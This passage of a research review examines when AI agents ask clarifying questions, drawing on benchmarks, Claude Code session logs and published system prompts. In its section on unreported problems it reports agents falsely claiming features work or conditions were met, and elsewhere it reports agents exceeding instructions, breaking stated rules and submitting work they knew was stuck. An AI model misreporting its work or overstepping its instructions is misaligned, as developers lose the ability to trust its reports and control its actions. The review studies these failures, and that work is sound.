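| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% |

Nine of the ten models labelled more than half of the ambiguous questions as ambiguous, but none asked about more than 5% of them. Su and Cardie conclude that models recognise ambiguity without acting on it.

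The results on clear questions weaken the claim that the models knew when a question was ambiguous. Qwen2.5-14B labeled about the same share of clear and ambiguous questions as ambiguous, so its high score mostly reflects a tendency to call everything ambiguous. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet separated the two groups best, each with a gap of about 24 percentage points between the shares they labeled ambiguous. But if GPT-4.1 asked whenever it judged a question ambiguous, it would ask about more than half of the clear ones. These models were reluctant to ask, and most of them also judged poorly when they should ask.

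The experiment may exaggerate the reluctance. The researchers told the models to answer the questions directly, which discourages asking. They also counted a reply that covered every interpretation of a question as an ordinary answer. But someone who asks who played Annie may prefer a list of three actresses to being asked which film they meant. The models are now old, and none of them was working as an agent.

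Adding relevant Wikipedia passages made clarifying questions even rarer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked for clarification on 2.3% of ambiguous questions without the passages and 0.3% with them. If agents react to files in the same way, a folder of sales data could make an agent less likely to ask which quarter the manager wants, even if nothing in the folder shows it. Su and Cardie suggest that training rewards direct answers more than questions, but they didn't test this.

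Agents also sometimes notice a problem in their work and carry on. Trinh and colleagues found that some write that they are stuck and then submit anyway. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash kept acting after it acknowledged that its task was missing. GPT-5.6-Sol acknowledged the missing task in fewer than 3% of its actions, but it returned so little of its reasoning that it may have noticed more often.

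### Rating the request separately

A single confidence score can't show whether an agent doubts the request or its own ability to carry it out. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, had agents separately rate, at each step, their confidence that the next action would help and how incomplete the request seemed, from 0 (complete) to 1 (missing critical details). Agents had to ask if the incompleteness rating reached 0.5.

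Matsnev tested five models on household tasks in ALFWorld and shopping tasks in WebShop. Half of the tasks left out a detail, such as which object to move or what colour to buy. Agents in the comparison conditions reported only one confidence score, though their prompts also told them to ask about ambiguous goals.

The main measure was F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, both calculated over whole runs rather than single questions. Rating the request raised average F1 from 0.39 with the simplest single-score method to 0.68 on household tasks, and from 0.18 to 0.46 on shopping tasks. The largest change was in GLM-4.7 on household tasks, where recall rose from 4.5% to 60.9% while precision fell from 98.5% to 73.7%.

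Liu and colleagues cite this study, along with Su and Cardie's, as evidence that models detect ambiguity but don't ask about it. The study is consistent with that claim but doesn't establish it, because Matsnev's prompt both told agents to look carefully for open choices and forced them to ask once their rating was high enough. GLM-4.7 may have already detected the gaps and needed the rule to make it ask, or it may have found them only because the prompt told it to look.

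The extra ratings may also distract agents from their work. Across all tests, average success fell from 28.6% with the simplest method to 27.0% with the two scores. Matsnev found runs in which the agent spent most of its reasoning debating whether the request was complete rather than what to do.

GPT-5.1 was also overconfident in every test. The average gap between its confidence and its success rate ranged from 24 to 66 percentage points. But these figures compare its confidence in its actions with whether it completed the task. An agent can know which curtains the user wants and still fail to find them, so the gap doesn't measure how well calibrated the agent is about the user's intent.

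### A second agent that looks for gaps

*Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) uses a separate agent to notice gaps. A main agent explores and edits the code while an "intent agent" monitors the work so far for signs of missing information. Edwards and Schuster tested this setup on vague versions of SWE-bench Verified issues and compared it with a single agent that did the programming and also checked for missing information at every turn.

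With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the pair solved 69.4% of the issues, the single agent solved 61.2%, and an agent that couldn't ask solved 54.8%. When the researchers told an agent that the issue was incomplete and required it to ask before starting, it solved 70.4%, according to a summary of *Ask or Assume?*. The pair did almost as well without being told that information was missing.

*When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), an article about the study, reports that the pair asked on 68.8% of the issues, with an average of 3.06 questions on each of those. On the rest, the pair solved 76.9% and an agent that couldn't ask solved 77.6%, so the pair lost almost nothing by not asking. One can calculate from these figures that success rose from about 44% to 66% on the issues where the pair did ask. The pair was evidently good at identifying when it needed an answer.

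The pair asked 41.8% of its questions early in the work and 43.4% in the middle. The single agent asked 43.9% of its questions late, when it had probably already written code based on a guess. The article interprets late questions as a sign that the agent noticed the gap late, but an agent that noticed early and delayed asking would produce the same pattern. The pair's advantage could also come partly from the extra computation a second agent uses.

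A pair built on another model, Kimi K2.6, also solved 69.4% of the issues, but it asked questions on 87% of them and averaged 8.71 questions on each of those. Across all issues, it asked more than three times as many questions for the same success rate, so separating the roles doesn't by itself prevent over-asking.

The March 2026 abstract refers to the pair's "well-calibrated uncertainty", while another version refers to its "well-calibrated information-seeking behavior". The second description is more accurate because the results show when the pair asked, not how sure it was.

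*CONTRA* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports that the method from *Ask or Assume?* often missed necessary questions on a different set of programming tasks. The *CONTRA* method first searches broadly for possible questions, then filters out the unnecessary ones. With a limit of five questions, it had the highest F1 of the methods compared for all four models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. So even with these newer models, the way an agent searches for gaps affects how many it finds.

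### Rewarding accurate confidence

Reinforcement learning can affect calibration as well as the willingness to ask. Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, found that training with ordinary right-or-wrong rewards made models' confidence less accurate. They had the model state its confidence along with each answer and used this reward instead:

reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

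Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. The average reward is about 0.43 if the model states a confidence of 0.95, and 0.49, the maximum for that answer, if it states 0.7. An ordinary outcome reward would average 0.7 whatever confidence the model stated. The new reward still favours better answers, because a model that states its true chance of being right, p, gets p² on average. Training with the new reward improved calibration without reducing accuracy.

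This work concerns a model's confidence in its answers to questions with known solutions, not its confidence about what a user meant. A model could become well calibrated about a quarter's sales total and still be overconfident about which quarter the manager wants.

Some newer work does address intent. Suri, Mathur and colleagues, in *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, separate uncertainty about what the user wants from uncertainty in the model's own predictions. Their reinforcement learning raised a small model's clarification accuracy from 36.5% to 65.2%, according to Matsnev. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* rewards questions that help identify the user's goal. Better questions don't show that the model's confidence is accurate, and no published study appears to have tested how reinforcement learning changes calibration about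 users' intent.

Damani and colleagues' reward could be adapted for such a test. A simulated user would have a hidden goal, and the agent would guess the goal and state its confidence. The guess would count as correct if it matched the goal. This could teach the agent to state 70% confidence in guesses that are right 70% of the time. It wouldn't necessarily teach the agent to ask, since an agent with nobody to answer it would still do best by guessing.

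### Choosing the remedy

Matsnev's results for GPT-5.1 suggest that the same model can need different remedies for different tasks. Matsnev also tried lowering the rating at which agents ask from the usual 0.5 to 0.25, and raising it to 0.75.

On household tasks, GPT-5.1 asked questions on 4% of incomplete requests at the highest threshold, 48% at the middle one and 62% at the lowest. When it asked, the request was incomplete at least 90% of the time. Its ratings were informative, and changing the instructions was enough to make it ask much more often with few needless questions. When a model detects gaps but doesn't ask about them, developers can change its instructions, or change its incentives by training it with a user who replies.

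On shopping tasks, the same changes raised the share of incomplete requests the model asked about only from 7% to 13%. At every threshold, most of the requests it asked about were complete, so it did worse than if it had asked at random. The model needs better judgement about which details shoppers care about, because making it more willing to ask would mainly produce more needless questions. Training on a mix of complete and incomplete requests might help, as it did when Shi and colleagues taught models to recognise unanswerable mathematics problems.

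## What deployed assistants do

Records of real use show how often agents ask questions and how often people have to step in. Unlike tests in which researchers deliberately leave information out of a request, these records don't identify what is missing.

### How often Claude Code asks

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It divides each session into turns, which start when the user sends a message and end when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts it. In a sample of 500,000 interactive sessions, Anthropic compared how often the agent asked for clarification with how often users interrupted it, at different levels of goal complexity. Claude classified the sessions. Privacy rules kept staff from reading them, so staff checked Claude's judgements against internal data where they could.

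Questions and interruptions both became more common as goals became more complex, and questions rose faster. Claude asked more than twice as often on the most complex goals as on the simplest. Cosmic's *What Anthropic's Agent Autonomy Research Means for Your Content Operations* (2026), an article from a software company, reports that on the most complex goals Claude asked a question in 16.4% of turns and was interrupted in 7.1%. These rates are consistent with the findings reposted in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, which put questions at more than twice the rate of interruptions on the hardest tasks.

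Anthropic takes the rise as a sign that Claude has some calibration about its own uncertainty. But complex goals also take more actions, which gives an agent more chances to ask. An agent with a 1% chance of asking at each action, regardless of the task, will ask in about 10% of ten-action turns and 22% of twenty-five-action turns. The share of turns in which it asks more than doubles, even though it has no sense of when it is unsure. Anthropic also warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions.

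### What the questions were about

Claude also sorted the reasons for stopping, using a sample of 500,000 completed turns. These were the most common.

| Why Claude stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

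Only the third reason is clearly about an underspecified request. The first is only sometimes about one, since the agent might be offering two designs that would do different things for the user, or two ways of writing the same program. A request for approval may leave an ambiguity unresolved. For example, a manager can give an agent permission to save the quarterly report without learning which quarter it covers.

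Users' reasons for interrupting give a rough idea of what the agent could have asked about. In 32% of a matching sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and some of them might have welcomed an earlier question. In another 17%, users stepped in because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 5%, they changed their requirements partway through, which a question at the start couldn't have prevented if they hadn't yet changed their minds.

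These figures don't measure whether Claude asked the right questions. Suppose that in 200 of 1,000 turns the agent needs an answer that only the user has, and that it asks in 164 turns. If all of its questions fall within those 200 turns, its recall is 82% and its precision is 100%. If only 40 of them do, its recall is 20% and its precision is 24%. The ask rate is 16.4% in both cases. If Claude makes an assumption without saying so and the user never notices, that also looks like a success in these records, because there is neither a question nor an interruption.

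### Lower rates in public session logs

Later figures from a different group of users are much lower. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public software projects between January and September 2026. The developers had chosen to install a tool that records their sessions and publishes them with the code. Claude Code asked for clarification in 3.0% to 3.2% of turns, depending on how much of the final code it wrote. Users interrupted it more often, in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns.

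Baumann and colleagues point out that their rate of questions, 3%, is far below Anthropic's 16.4%. Part of the difference is because Anthropic's figure covers only the most complex goals. The two studies may also count different things. *SWE-chat*'s example of a clarifying question is a call to AskUserQuestion, a tool that presents the user with a set of options. All the agents in the dataset together made 8,601 such calls in response to about 229,000 prompts, or nearly 4 per 100. This is close enough to 3% to suggest that the researchers counted uses of the tool. If so, they missed any question that Claude typed at the end of a reply.

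The users differ too. The developers in *SWE-chat* are early adopters working in public, and about 16% of the sessions come from the company that makes the recording tool.

The trend within this dataset is more informative than the comparison with Anthropic. As developers handed over more of the work, agents kept asking questions at about the same rate. The share of sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code rose from under 20% in February to over 50% by the end of the period. Agents did ask more often when there was more to decide, stopping to ask in 6.8% of turns that involved writing code and 2.7% of turns that involved explaining or testing it.

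Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and counts decisions rather than questions. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, meaning what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done. Claude made the other 30%, along with about 80% of the decisions about how to carry out the work. That 30% will include both choices that users were happy to leave to Claude and unstated assumptions, but the count can't separate them.

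Most of the work in the June study was short. A typical session had about four turns, and each prompt led to about ten actions on average, though sometimes more than a hundred. The study excluded sessions that ran with no person present. Its records therefore contain relatively little of the long, unsupervised work that the argument about training concerns.

### Planning modes and permission requests

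Claude Code has other ways to reveal a misunderstanding before it does damage. In plan mode, the agent investigates and proposes a plan, and the user can redirect it before it changes any code. The AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* compares the product in plan mode to a simple chatbot, but with automatic approval turned on, the agent can take many steps without asking permission.

A plan can reveal an assumption the agent didn't think to ask about. If step two is "add up sales from October to December", the manager can correct the quarter before the agent builds anything on it. The *SWE-chat* logs contain some evidence that people use plans this way. In 14.7% of the turns that users interrupted, the agent's last action was to present a finished plan, although that action made up only 0.1% of all tool calls. Some clustering is likely because users are expected to respond to a finished plan, but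 they still redirected the agent at a point where a correction takes little work.

Plan mode also makes Anthropic's figures harder to interpret. Anthropic notes that the mode may affect how often Claude stops, and an agent that is proposing a plan will naturally offer choices between approaches.

Permission requests serve a different purpose from clarifying questions. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve actions such as running a command or editing a file. This protects against dangerous commands, but each approval covers one small step, and every step toward the wrong report can look harmless. Many users also stop approving each step individually. New users let Claude run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, a share that rises to over 40% by their 750th session. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.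 Anthropic concludes that they have moved from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. This works if someone is watching, but a manager in meetings until four would not see the mistake until the report was finished.

### When developers correct an agent's reading

In the session logs from *SWE-chat*, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in their next message after roughly 46% of turns. This figure is too broad to measure misunderstandings, because it includes bugs and users who changed their minds. The language model that labelled the messages agreed with human experts on whether a message was pushback only 79% of the time.

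Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, separated the reasons developers push back. They gathered 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects, including 5,785 from an earlier version of *SWE-chat*, so the two studies partly overlap. A language model searched each session for episodes in which the developer pushed back, and a second pass discarded those that the conversation didn't support, leaving 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

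The agent had misread what the developer wanted in 27% of the episodes. In 44% of those cases, the developer had left an important gap in the request and the agent filled it with something plausible. One agent that was asked for pagination built a page that loads more items as the user scrolls, when the developer wanted numbered pages to click through. These percentages come to about 1,900 episodes, or one for every eleven sessions. (They aren't spread evenly, and some sessions have several.)

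A clarifying question could have prevented many of those misreadings, but other kinds of trouble were more common. In 38% of the episodes, the agent broke a rule the developer had stated outright. Asking would not have helped in those cases, because the agent already had the instruction. This looks more like the problem that Liu and colleagues produced in small models, whose actions came to depend less on the task description after training. In some of the rule-breaking cases, agents kept requesting confirmation after developers had told them not to, so over-asking also occurs in practice.

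In about 10% of the episodes, the agent did more than the developer asked, for instance by treating a question about the code as permission to change it. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that some of its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to do more than was intended.

In 90.5% of episodes, the developer lost only time and some trust in the agent, and only 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. Tang and colleagues also report that, among problems whose fix appears in the log, 91% were fixed after the developer complained and only 3% were fixed by the agent correcting itself. These figures may understate how often agents catch their own errors, because the study only counts problems that a developer complained about and so leaves out mistakes that an agent repaired before anyone objected.

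The same rule excludes wrong guesses that nobody caught and those that developers fixed without mentioning it. The labels for causes are less reliable than the other labels because the two experts agreed on them only 65% of the time. The one-in-eleven figure is best read as a rough count of the misreadings that people noticed and complained about.

### Instructions about asking

How often an assistant asks clarifying questions depends on its system prompt as well as its training. The system prompt is text that the model receives at the start of every conversation, and developers change it from one version to the next. Willison (2026) writes in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* that Anthropic is the only major AI company that publishes these prompts for its chat products. Readers can compare the advice on ambiguous requests across versions in Anthropic's archive,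 *System Prompts*.

| Model | Date of prompt | Advice on ambiguous requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 and January 2026 | Try to address the request before asking, and avoid more than one question per response |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | The same, plus a separate section on when to act and when to ask |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | Try to address the request before asking |

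The section added to the Opus 4.7 prompt strongly favors acting over asking. It says that when minor details are missing, people usually want "a reasonable attempt now, not to be interviewed first". Claude should ask first only if it can't answer without the missing information, as when someone mentions an attachment that isn't there. If a tool such as a search or a calendar might provide that information, Claude should use it before asking. Once Claude has started a task, it should continue until it has a complete answer.

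Under these instructions, Claude would sensibly look for old reports before asking the manager which quarter to use. If it found none, it would probably pick a quarter and write the report, since the request is answerable and the gap looks minor. The instructions don't require Claude to tell the user which quarter it chose, so it might or might not state its assumption.

Neither the Opus 4.5 prompt nor the Fable 5.1 prompt has such a section, and the Fable 5.1 prompt also drops the limit of one question per response. It does include an instruction to admit ignorance rather than guess when the model has no basis for a fact such as a name or a figure, but this doesn't cover guesses about what the user meant.

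A developer may delete an instruction because the new model already behaves that way without it, so the missing section doesn't show that Anthropic wanted Fable 5.1 to ask more. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, argues that these prompts have to keep up with changes in both models and products. The archive is also incomplete. It covers Anthropic's chat apps but not Claude Code, so it can't explain the rates in the session logs, and Willison notes that important parts of the chat prompts remain unpublished.

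The prompts also work against some of the training. Anthropic reports that it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions about ambiguous tasks, but it instructs Claude in its chat apps to try first. Someone who saw only the finished product could easily attribute to training a habit that the instructions encourage.

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document on how its models should behave. An earlier version included a rule to state assumptions and ask clarifying questions when appropriate, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. The rule was a guideline, and users and developers can override guidelines, as OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* explains. A company that builds a product on OpenAI's models can therefore tell them to ask less.

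The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) discusses actions more directly, with the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop." To avoid this, the assistant should work out which of its actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask as appropriate. This is close to the cost-benefit rule for questions, because the decision to ask depends on what would happen if the assumption were wrong. In Anthropic's section for Opus 4.7, it depends mainly on whether Claude can produce an answer at all. However, the Model Spec is a general standard that includes agents with access to people's files, while Anthropic's prompt is for a chat app, where most mistakes waste a minute or two of the reader's time.

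OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a more recent model whose policy on asking varies with the stakes. The model fills routine gaps from context and asks when the answer could change the outcome. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, it can send a question and carry on with work that doesn't depend on the reply. If no reply comes, it proceeds on sensible assumptions where appropriate, but keeps waiting before it makes consequential decisions.

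Asking without stopping work makes a question much less disruptive, but the model still has to recognise which decisions are consequential. If it treats the choice of quarter as routine, it will neither ask nor wait. OpenAI's announcement is promotional and relies on examples, so it is better evidence of what the company wants the model to do than of how reliably the model does it.

A published instruction shows what a developer intends. Measuring its effect requires changing the instruction while keeping the model the same. Vijayvargiya and colleagues did this with Claude Sonnet 4, which asked about more of the vague software issues when given a stronger prompt.

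### Problems that agents don't report

An agent that doesn't ask about a problem can still mention it when it delivers the work. In 23% of the episodes that Tang and colleagues collected, the agent instead misreported what it had done, for example by claiming that a feature worked when it didn't. In more than a quarter of those cases, it claimed to have met a condition the developer set when the log showed it hadn't. Misreports made up a growing share of episodes between February 2025 and April 2026, but episodes of all kinds became less frequent, and the increase in share wasn't statistically significant when the researchers analyzed code editors and command-line tools separately.

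Failing to report a problem can do the same harm as failing to ask about it. If the January sales file is missing and the agent leaves those sales out of its report without saying so, the manager has no reason to suspect that the total is too low. A question would have solved the problem early, and a note in the report would at least have made it visible.

Tang and colleagues suggest that training rewards may favour working code and responses that sound finished, because honest reporting is harder to measure. Their logs can't be used to test this explanation, since most don't record which model the developer was using.

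### The case for trying first

Developers have good reasons to favour an attempt over a question. Answering takes time, and a person who has to answer three questions before seeing any work may doubt that the agent is useful. In a chat or a short coding turn, a wrong attempt also wastes little time. The median Claude Code turn lasts about 45 seconds according to Anthropic, and about 20 seconds in *SWE-chat*.

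Suppose a manager needs one minute to answer an agent's question and two minutes to read a wrong draft and send it back. Asking first saves time only if the draft is more than 50% likely to be wrong. If the manager must also wait 45 minutes for a new draft, asking first saves time whenever the chance of a mistake is above about 2%. An instruction to try first can therefore suit nearly every turn in a chat app and still be bad advice for a long task. Long turns are rare, but the 99.9th percentile of turn length in Claude Code rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes by January 2026, before falling somewhat.

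A draft can also reveal preferences that a question would miss. Tang and colleagues cite a study of 11,579 coding sessions in which developers rarely specified a task fully at the start and instead refined their requests as they went. They may not have known some of what they wanted until they saw the agent's work. A manager who can't say in advance how to break down the sales figures might look at a table by product and realise that the board will want it by region. When people work this way, some of the corrections in session logs are a normal part of deciding what to build, and an agent that tried to prevent them all with questions would be exhausting to use.

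Trying first only works when the user can see from the draft what the agent chose. The developer who wanted numbered pages could see the mistake as soon as the page loaded. A report on the wrong quarter can look correct, so the agent needs to put the dates where the manager will see them.

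## Measuring questions by removing information from tasks

Session logs show when an agent asked a question, but not what it needed to ask about. To know what it needs, researchers can remove a piece of information from a complete task and record what they removed. A simulated user can then supply the information if the agent asks for it, and a check on the finished work shows whether the agent got what it needed.

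Researchers at Scale AI, a company that builds training data and tests for AI developers, created two detailed tests of this kind for long tasks. LHAW (Pu and colleagues, February 2026) deletes details from the instructions, so information is missing from the start. HiL-Bench (Trinh and colleagues, April 2026) plants several gaps in each task, and the agent usually has to begin work before it can see them.

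### How LHAW makes a task incomplete

Pu and colleagues used tasks from MCP-Atlas, TheAgentCompany and SWE-Bench Pro. They kept tasks that agents could largely complete when given full instructions, because otherwise a failure might not be caused by the missing detail.

A language model splits each task's instructions into segments and labels them as goals, constraints, inputs or context. In one task, the agent must calculate employees' earnings from an attendance file and a list of salary rates, then save the result under a particular file name. The model scores each segment at 0, 0.5 or 1 on two scales. Criticality is how badly the task goes if the agent uses the wrong value, and guessability is how easily the agent could recover the right value by itself. The two scores give each segment a priority for removal:

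priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

A wrong output file name makes the task fail, and an agent has no way to guess the right one, so the file name's priority is 1 × (1 − 0) = 1. A wrong input file also makes the task fail, but the agent might find the right one by listing the folder, so its priority is 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. This is a rough version of the value-of-information rule, which multiplies the loss from a wrong guess by the chance of guessing wrong.

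The model then deletes one or two segments and tidies the sentence. In one version of the payroll task, it deletes the instruction to calculate earnings. The remaining instructions still require the agent to use both files and create a column called "Total Earnings", so it could easily guess what to do. The scores alone are therefore not enough to establish that a gap matters.

The researchers had agents attempt each shortened task several times with nobody to ask, then sorted the 285 variants they kept by the results of those attempts.

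| Class | Result of the trials | Variants |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | Every attempt failed | 121 |
| Divergent | Some attempts succeeded, but the results varied | 94 |
| Benign | Every attempt succeeded | 70 |

Sometimes deleting information produces a different task instead of an incomplete one. For example, removing the ages from a request for all users aged 18 to 34 leaves a clear request for all users. The researchers had the same language model look for such cases so they could discard them. It found 18 among the 233 candidates from TheAgentCompany.

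Researchers can use the benign variants to detect needless questions, because agents can work out the missing detail themselves. But a variant's class depends on which agents did the trials. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45% of the outcome-critical variants from SWE-Bench Pro without asking.

### Ask rate and gain per question

In the main experiment, five models attempted every variant three times without a user and three times with one, except on SWE-Bench Pro, where only four of the models were tested. GPT-4.1 played the user. It was given the complete task and told to supply only what was missing. The agents were told that critical information might be missing and that they should ask for it.

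The ask rate is the share of runs in which the agent asks at least one question. Gain per question is the percentage-point improvement in pass@3 divided by the number of questions the agent asked across all its runs. The table gives the results for MCP-Atlas.

| Model | Pass@3, full task | Pass@3, no user | Pass@3, with user | Ask rate | Gain per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% | 0.07 |
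| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% | 0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 63% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% | 0.15 |

GPT-5.2 asked about 484 questions in 300 runs and solved 32 more of the 100 tasks, so its gain of 0.07 means one more task solved for every 15 questions, not a seven-point rise in success from each question. Opus 4.5 asked about 207 questions and solved 31 more tasks, or one for every seven questions. The ask rates may be somewhat too high. Elsewhere the paper counts 280 runs with questions for GPT-5.2 and 188 for Opus 4.5, which would make their ask rates 93% and 63%.

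Many of GPT-5.2's questions were useful, although Pu and colleagues conclude that it asks too much. It did get less from each question, but on outcome-critical variants its success rose from 14% without a user to 76% with one, the highest of the five models. On benign variants its success fell from 95% to 85%, a difference of only two tasks.

On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 seems to have shown good judgement in asking often. It asked in 81% of runs, and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%, slightly above the 88% it reached with full instructions. It also had the highest gain per question, at 0.08. Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of runs, and its success rate stayed at 79%.

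Part of that rise may come from how the researchers sorted the tasks. Without a user, GPT-5.2 solved none of the outcome-critical variants in SWE-Bench Pro and all of the others, which is what one would see if the researchers had used those same runs to sort the variants. If they did, GPT-5.2 would have done better on some of the failed tasks on a second try, even without asking a question. Gemini 3 Flash's results give an idea of how much scores can vary without any questions. It never asked one on SWE-Bench Pro, yet its average score for partial progress was 7 points higher when a user was available.

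Gain per question is also unreliable for a model that rarely asks. The highest figure in the study is 0.24, for Gemini 3 Pro on TheAgentCompany. Its pass@3 rose by 4.8 points, which implies that it asked only about 20 questions, and the improvement amounts to about four tasks.

Ask rates also don't carry over well from one experiment to another. On TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.2 asked in 87% of runs, Sonnet 4.5 in 79% and Gemini 3 Flash in 32%. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* used tasks from the same collection and gave a similar warning, but their rates were 52%, 23% and 0%.

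A language model also reviewed the questions for flaws. It flagged over-asking in 38% of the runs where GPT-5.2 asked something, compared with 8% for Gemini 3 Flash. The most common flaw overall was combining several questions in one message. Combined questions may be harder to answer, but a manager might well prefer one message about the quarter and the currency to two interruptions.

### A waiting supervisor and a busy executive

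To see whether agents adjust to how disruptive an interruption would be, Pu and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 different descriptions of the user on MCP-Atlas. One described a supervisor sitting with the agent and waiting to answer. Another described an executive whom the agent should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure. The gains in the table are in average progress through each task's checkpoints, not in pass@3.

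| Description of the user | Questions in 300 runs | Gain from having a user | Gain per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy executive | 124 | 16.7 points | 0.13 |
| No description | 186 | 23.3 points | 0.13 |
| Working on other tasks, but available | 241 | 23.8 points | 0.10 |
| Waiting supervisor | 266 | 25.6 points | 0.09 |

The averages understate how quickly the benefit of extra questions fell. Moving from the executive to no description came with 62 more questions and 6.6 more points, or about 0.11 points per additional question. Moving from no description to the supervisor came with another 80 questions but only 2.3 more points, or about 0.03 per additional question. A developer deciding how readily an agent should ask needs to know how much additional questions help, which an average over all questions doesn't show.

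Sonnet 4.5 also adjusted to the task. It asked an average of 0.99 questions per run on outcome-critical variants with the supervisor, and 0.22 on benign variants with the executive. However, the description of the supervisor also told the agent not to guess, and the description of the executive told it to make reasonable assumptions about minor details. The experiment shows that the model follows such instructions, but not that it would ask a busy person fewer questions without them.

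Instructions that never mention the user can also change how often a model asks questions. When GPT-5.2 had to write an explicit plan before acting on tasks from TheAgentCompany, its ask rate on benign variants rose from 58% to 88%, even though it could already do nearly all of these variants without asking. Planning may draw a model's attention to every open choice, including those it could settle alone.

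### How HiL-Bench hides its gaps

HiL-Bench contains 300 tasks with 1,131 blockers, which are planted gaps that the agent can't resolve without asking. Most tasks have three to five blockers. Half of the tasks are software repairs from SWE-Bench Pro. The other half come from BIRD, a collection of questions about databases that the agent answers by writing SQL queries.

People with experience in each field planted the blockers. About 42% are missing facts, such as the version number for a warning message. Another 36% are ambiguous requests, such as asking for data from a platform's "early days". The other 22% are contradictions, such as asking for patients who are both middle-aged and geriatric.

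Trinh and colleagues rejected any blocker that an agent could guess or find. A missing number of retries doesn't qualify, because an experienced programmer would guess three, but a missing timeout in exact milliseconds might. The answer to one blocker can't reveal the answer to another, and none of the answers appears in the agent's files. They also kept a task only if agents almost always failed it without a user to ask and at least one model usually succeeded when given all the answers.

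HiL-Bench therefore has no equivalent of LHAW's benign variants. Every planted gap is worth asking about, so an agent can over-ask only by asking about something else or about a gap it has already resolved.

Most blockers become apparent during the work. For example, a request to filter films by overall rating looks clear until the agent opens the database and finds seven similar rating columns. To test how much this matters, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the text of the SQL tasks and a way to ask questions, but no access to the databases. It resolved 11% of the blockers, compared with 61% when it could explore the databases. Contradictions were the least affected, because the conflicting statements often appear together in the request.

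The agent asks through a tool that compares its question with a list of the blockers. If the question matches one, the tool returns the stored answer. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". Broad questions fail, and a question that covers two blockers gets only one answer. In a check against human labels, the language model that does the matching recognised 91% of valid questions.

### Ask-F1

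HiL-Bench scores questions with Ask-F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of questions that hit a blocker) and recall (the share of blockers resolved):

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The agent in the earlier example, which asks 50 questions to resolve four of five blockers, has 80% recall and 8% precision. Its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 ÷ 0.88, or 14.5%, while an ordinary average would be 44%. Ask-F1 is a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so an agent can't score well by asking about everything. An agent that asks one good question and guesses the other four answers has 100% precision but only 20% recall, so its Ask-F1 is 33%.

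Ask-F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, but users may not. On a task with five blockers, an agent that asks ten questions and resolves four blockers has 40% precision and 80% recall. Another agent that asks an average of 2.5 questions and resolves two blockers has 80% precision and 40% recall. Both have an Ask-F1 score of 53%, but the first is better for someone who can't use a report with mistakes in it, and the second is better for someone who has very little time to answer questions.

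Gain per question, by contrast, depends on whether the answers improved the finished work. A model that asks good questions but can't write the code would have a high Ask-F1 and a low gain per question.

### Scores when agents have to ask

Trinh and colleagues tested four models with all the answers supplied in advance, and again with only the tool for asking.

| Task and model | Pass@3, all answers supplied | Pass@3, had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 | Questions per task |
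|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL, Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% | 4.5 |
| SQL, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% | 6.6 |
| SQL, GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% | 1.7 |
| SQL, GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% | 1.0 |
| Software, Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% | 4.7 |
| Software, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% | 2.7 |
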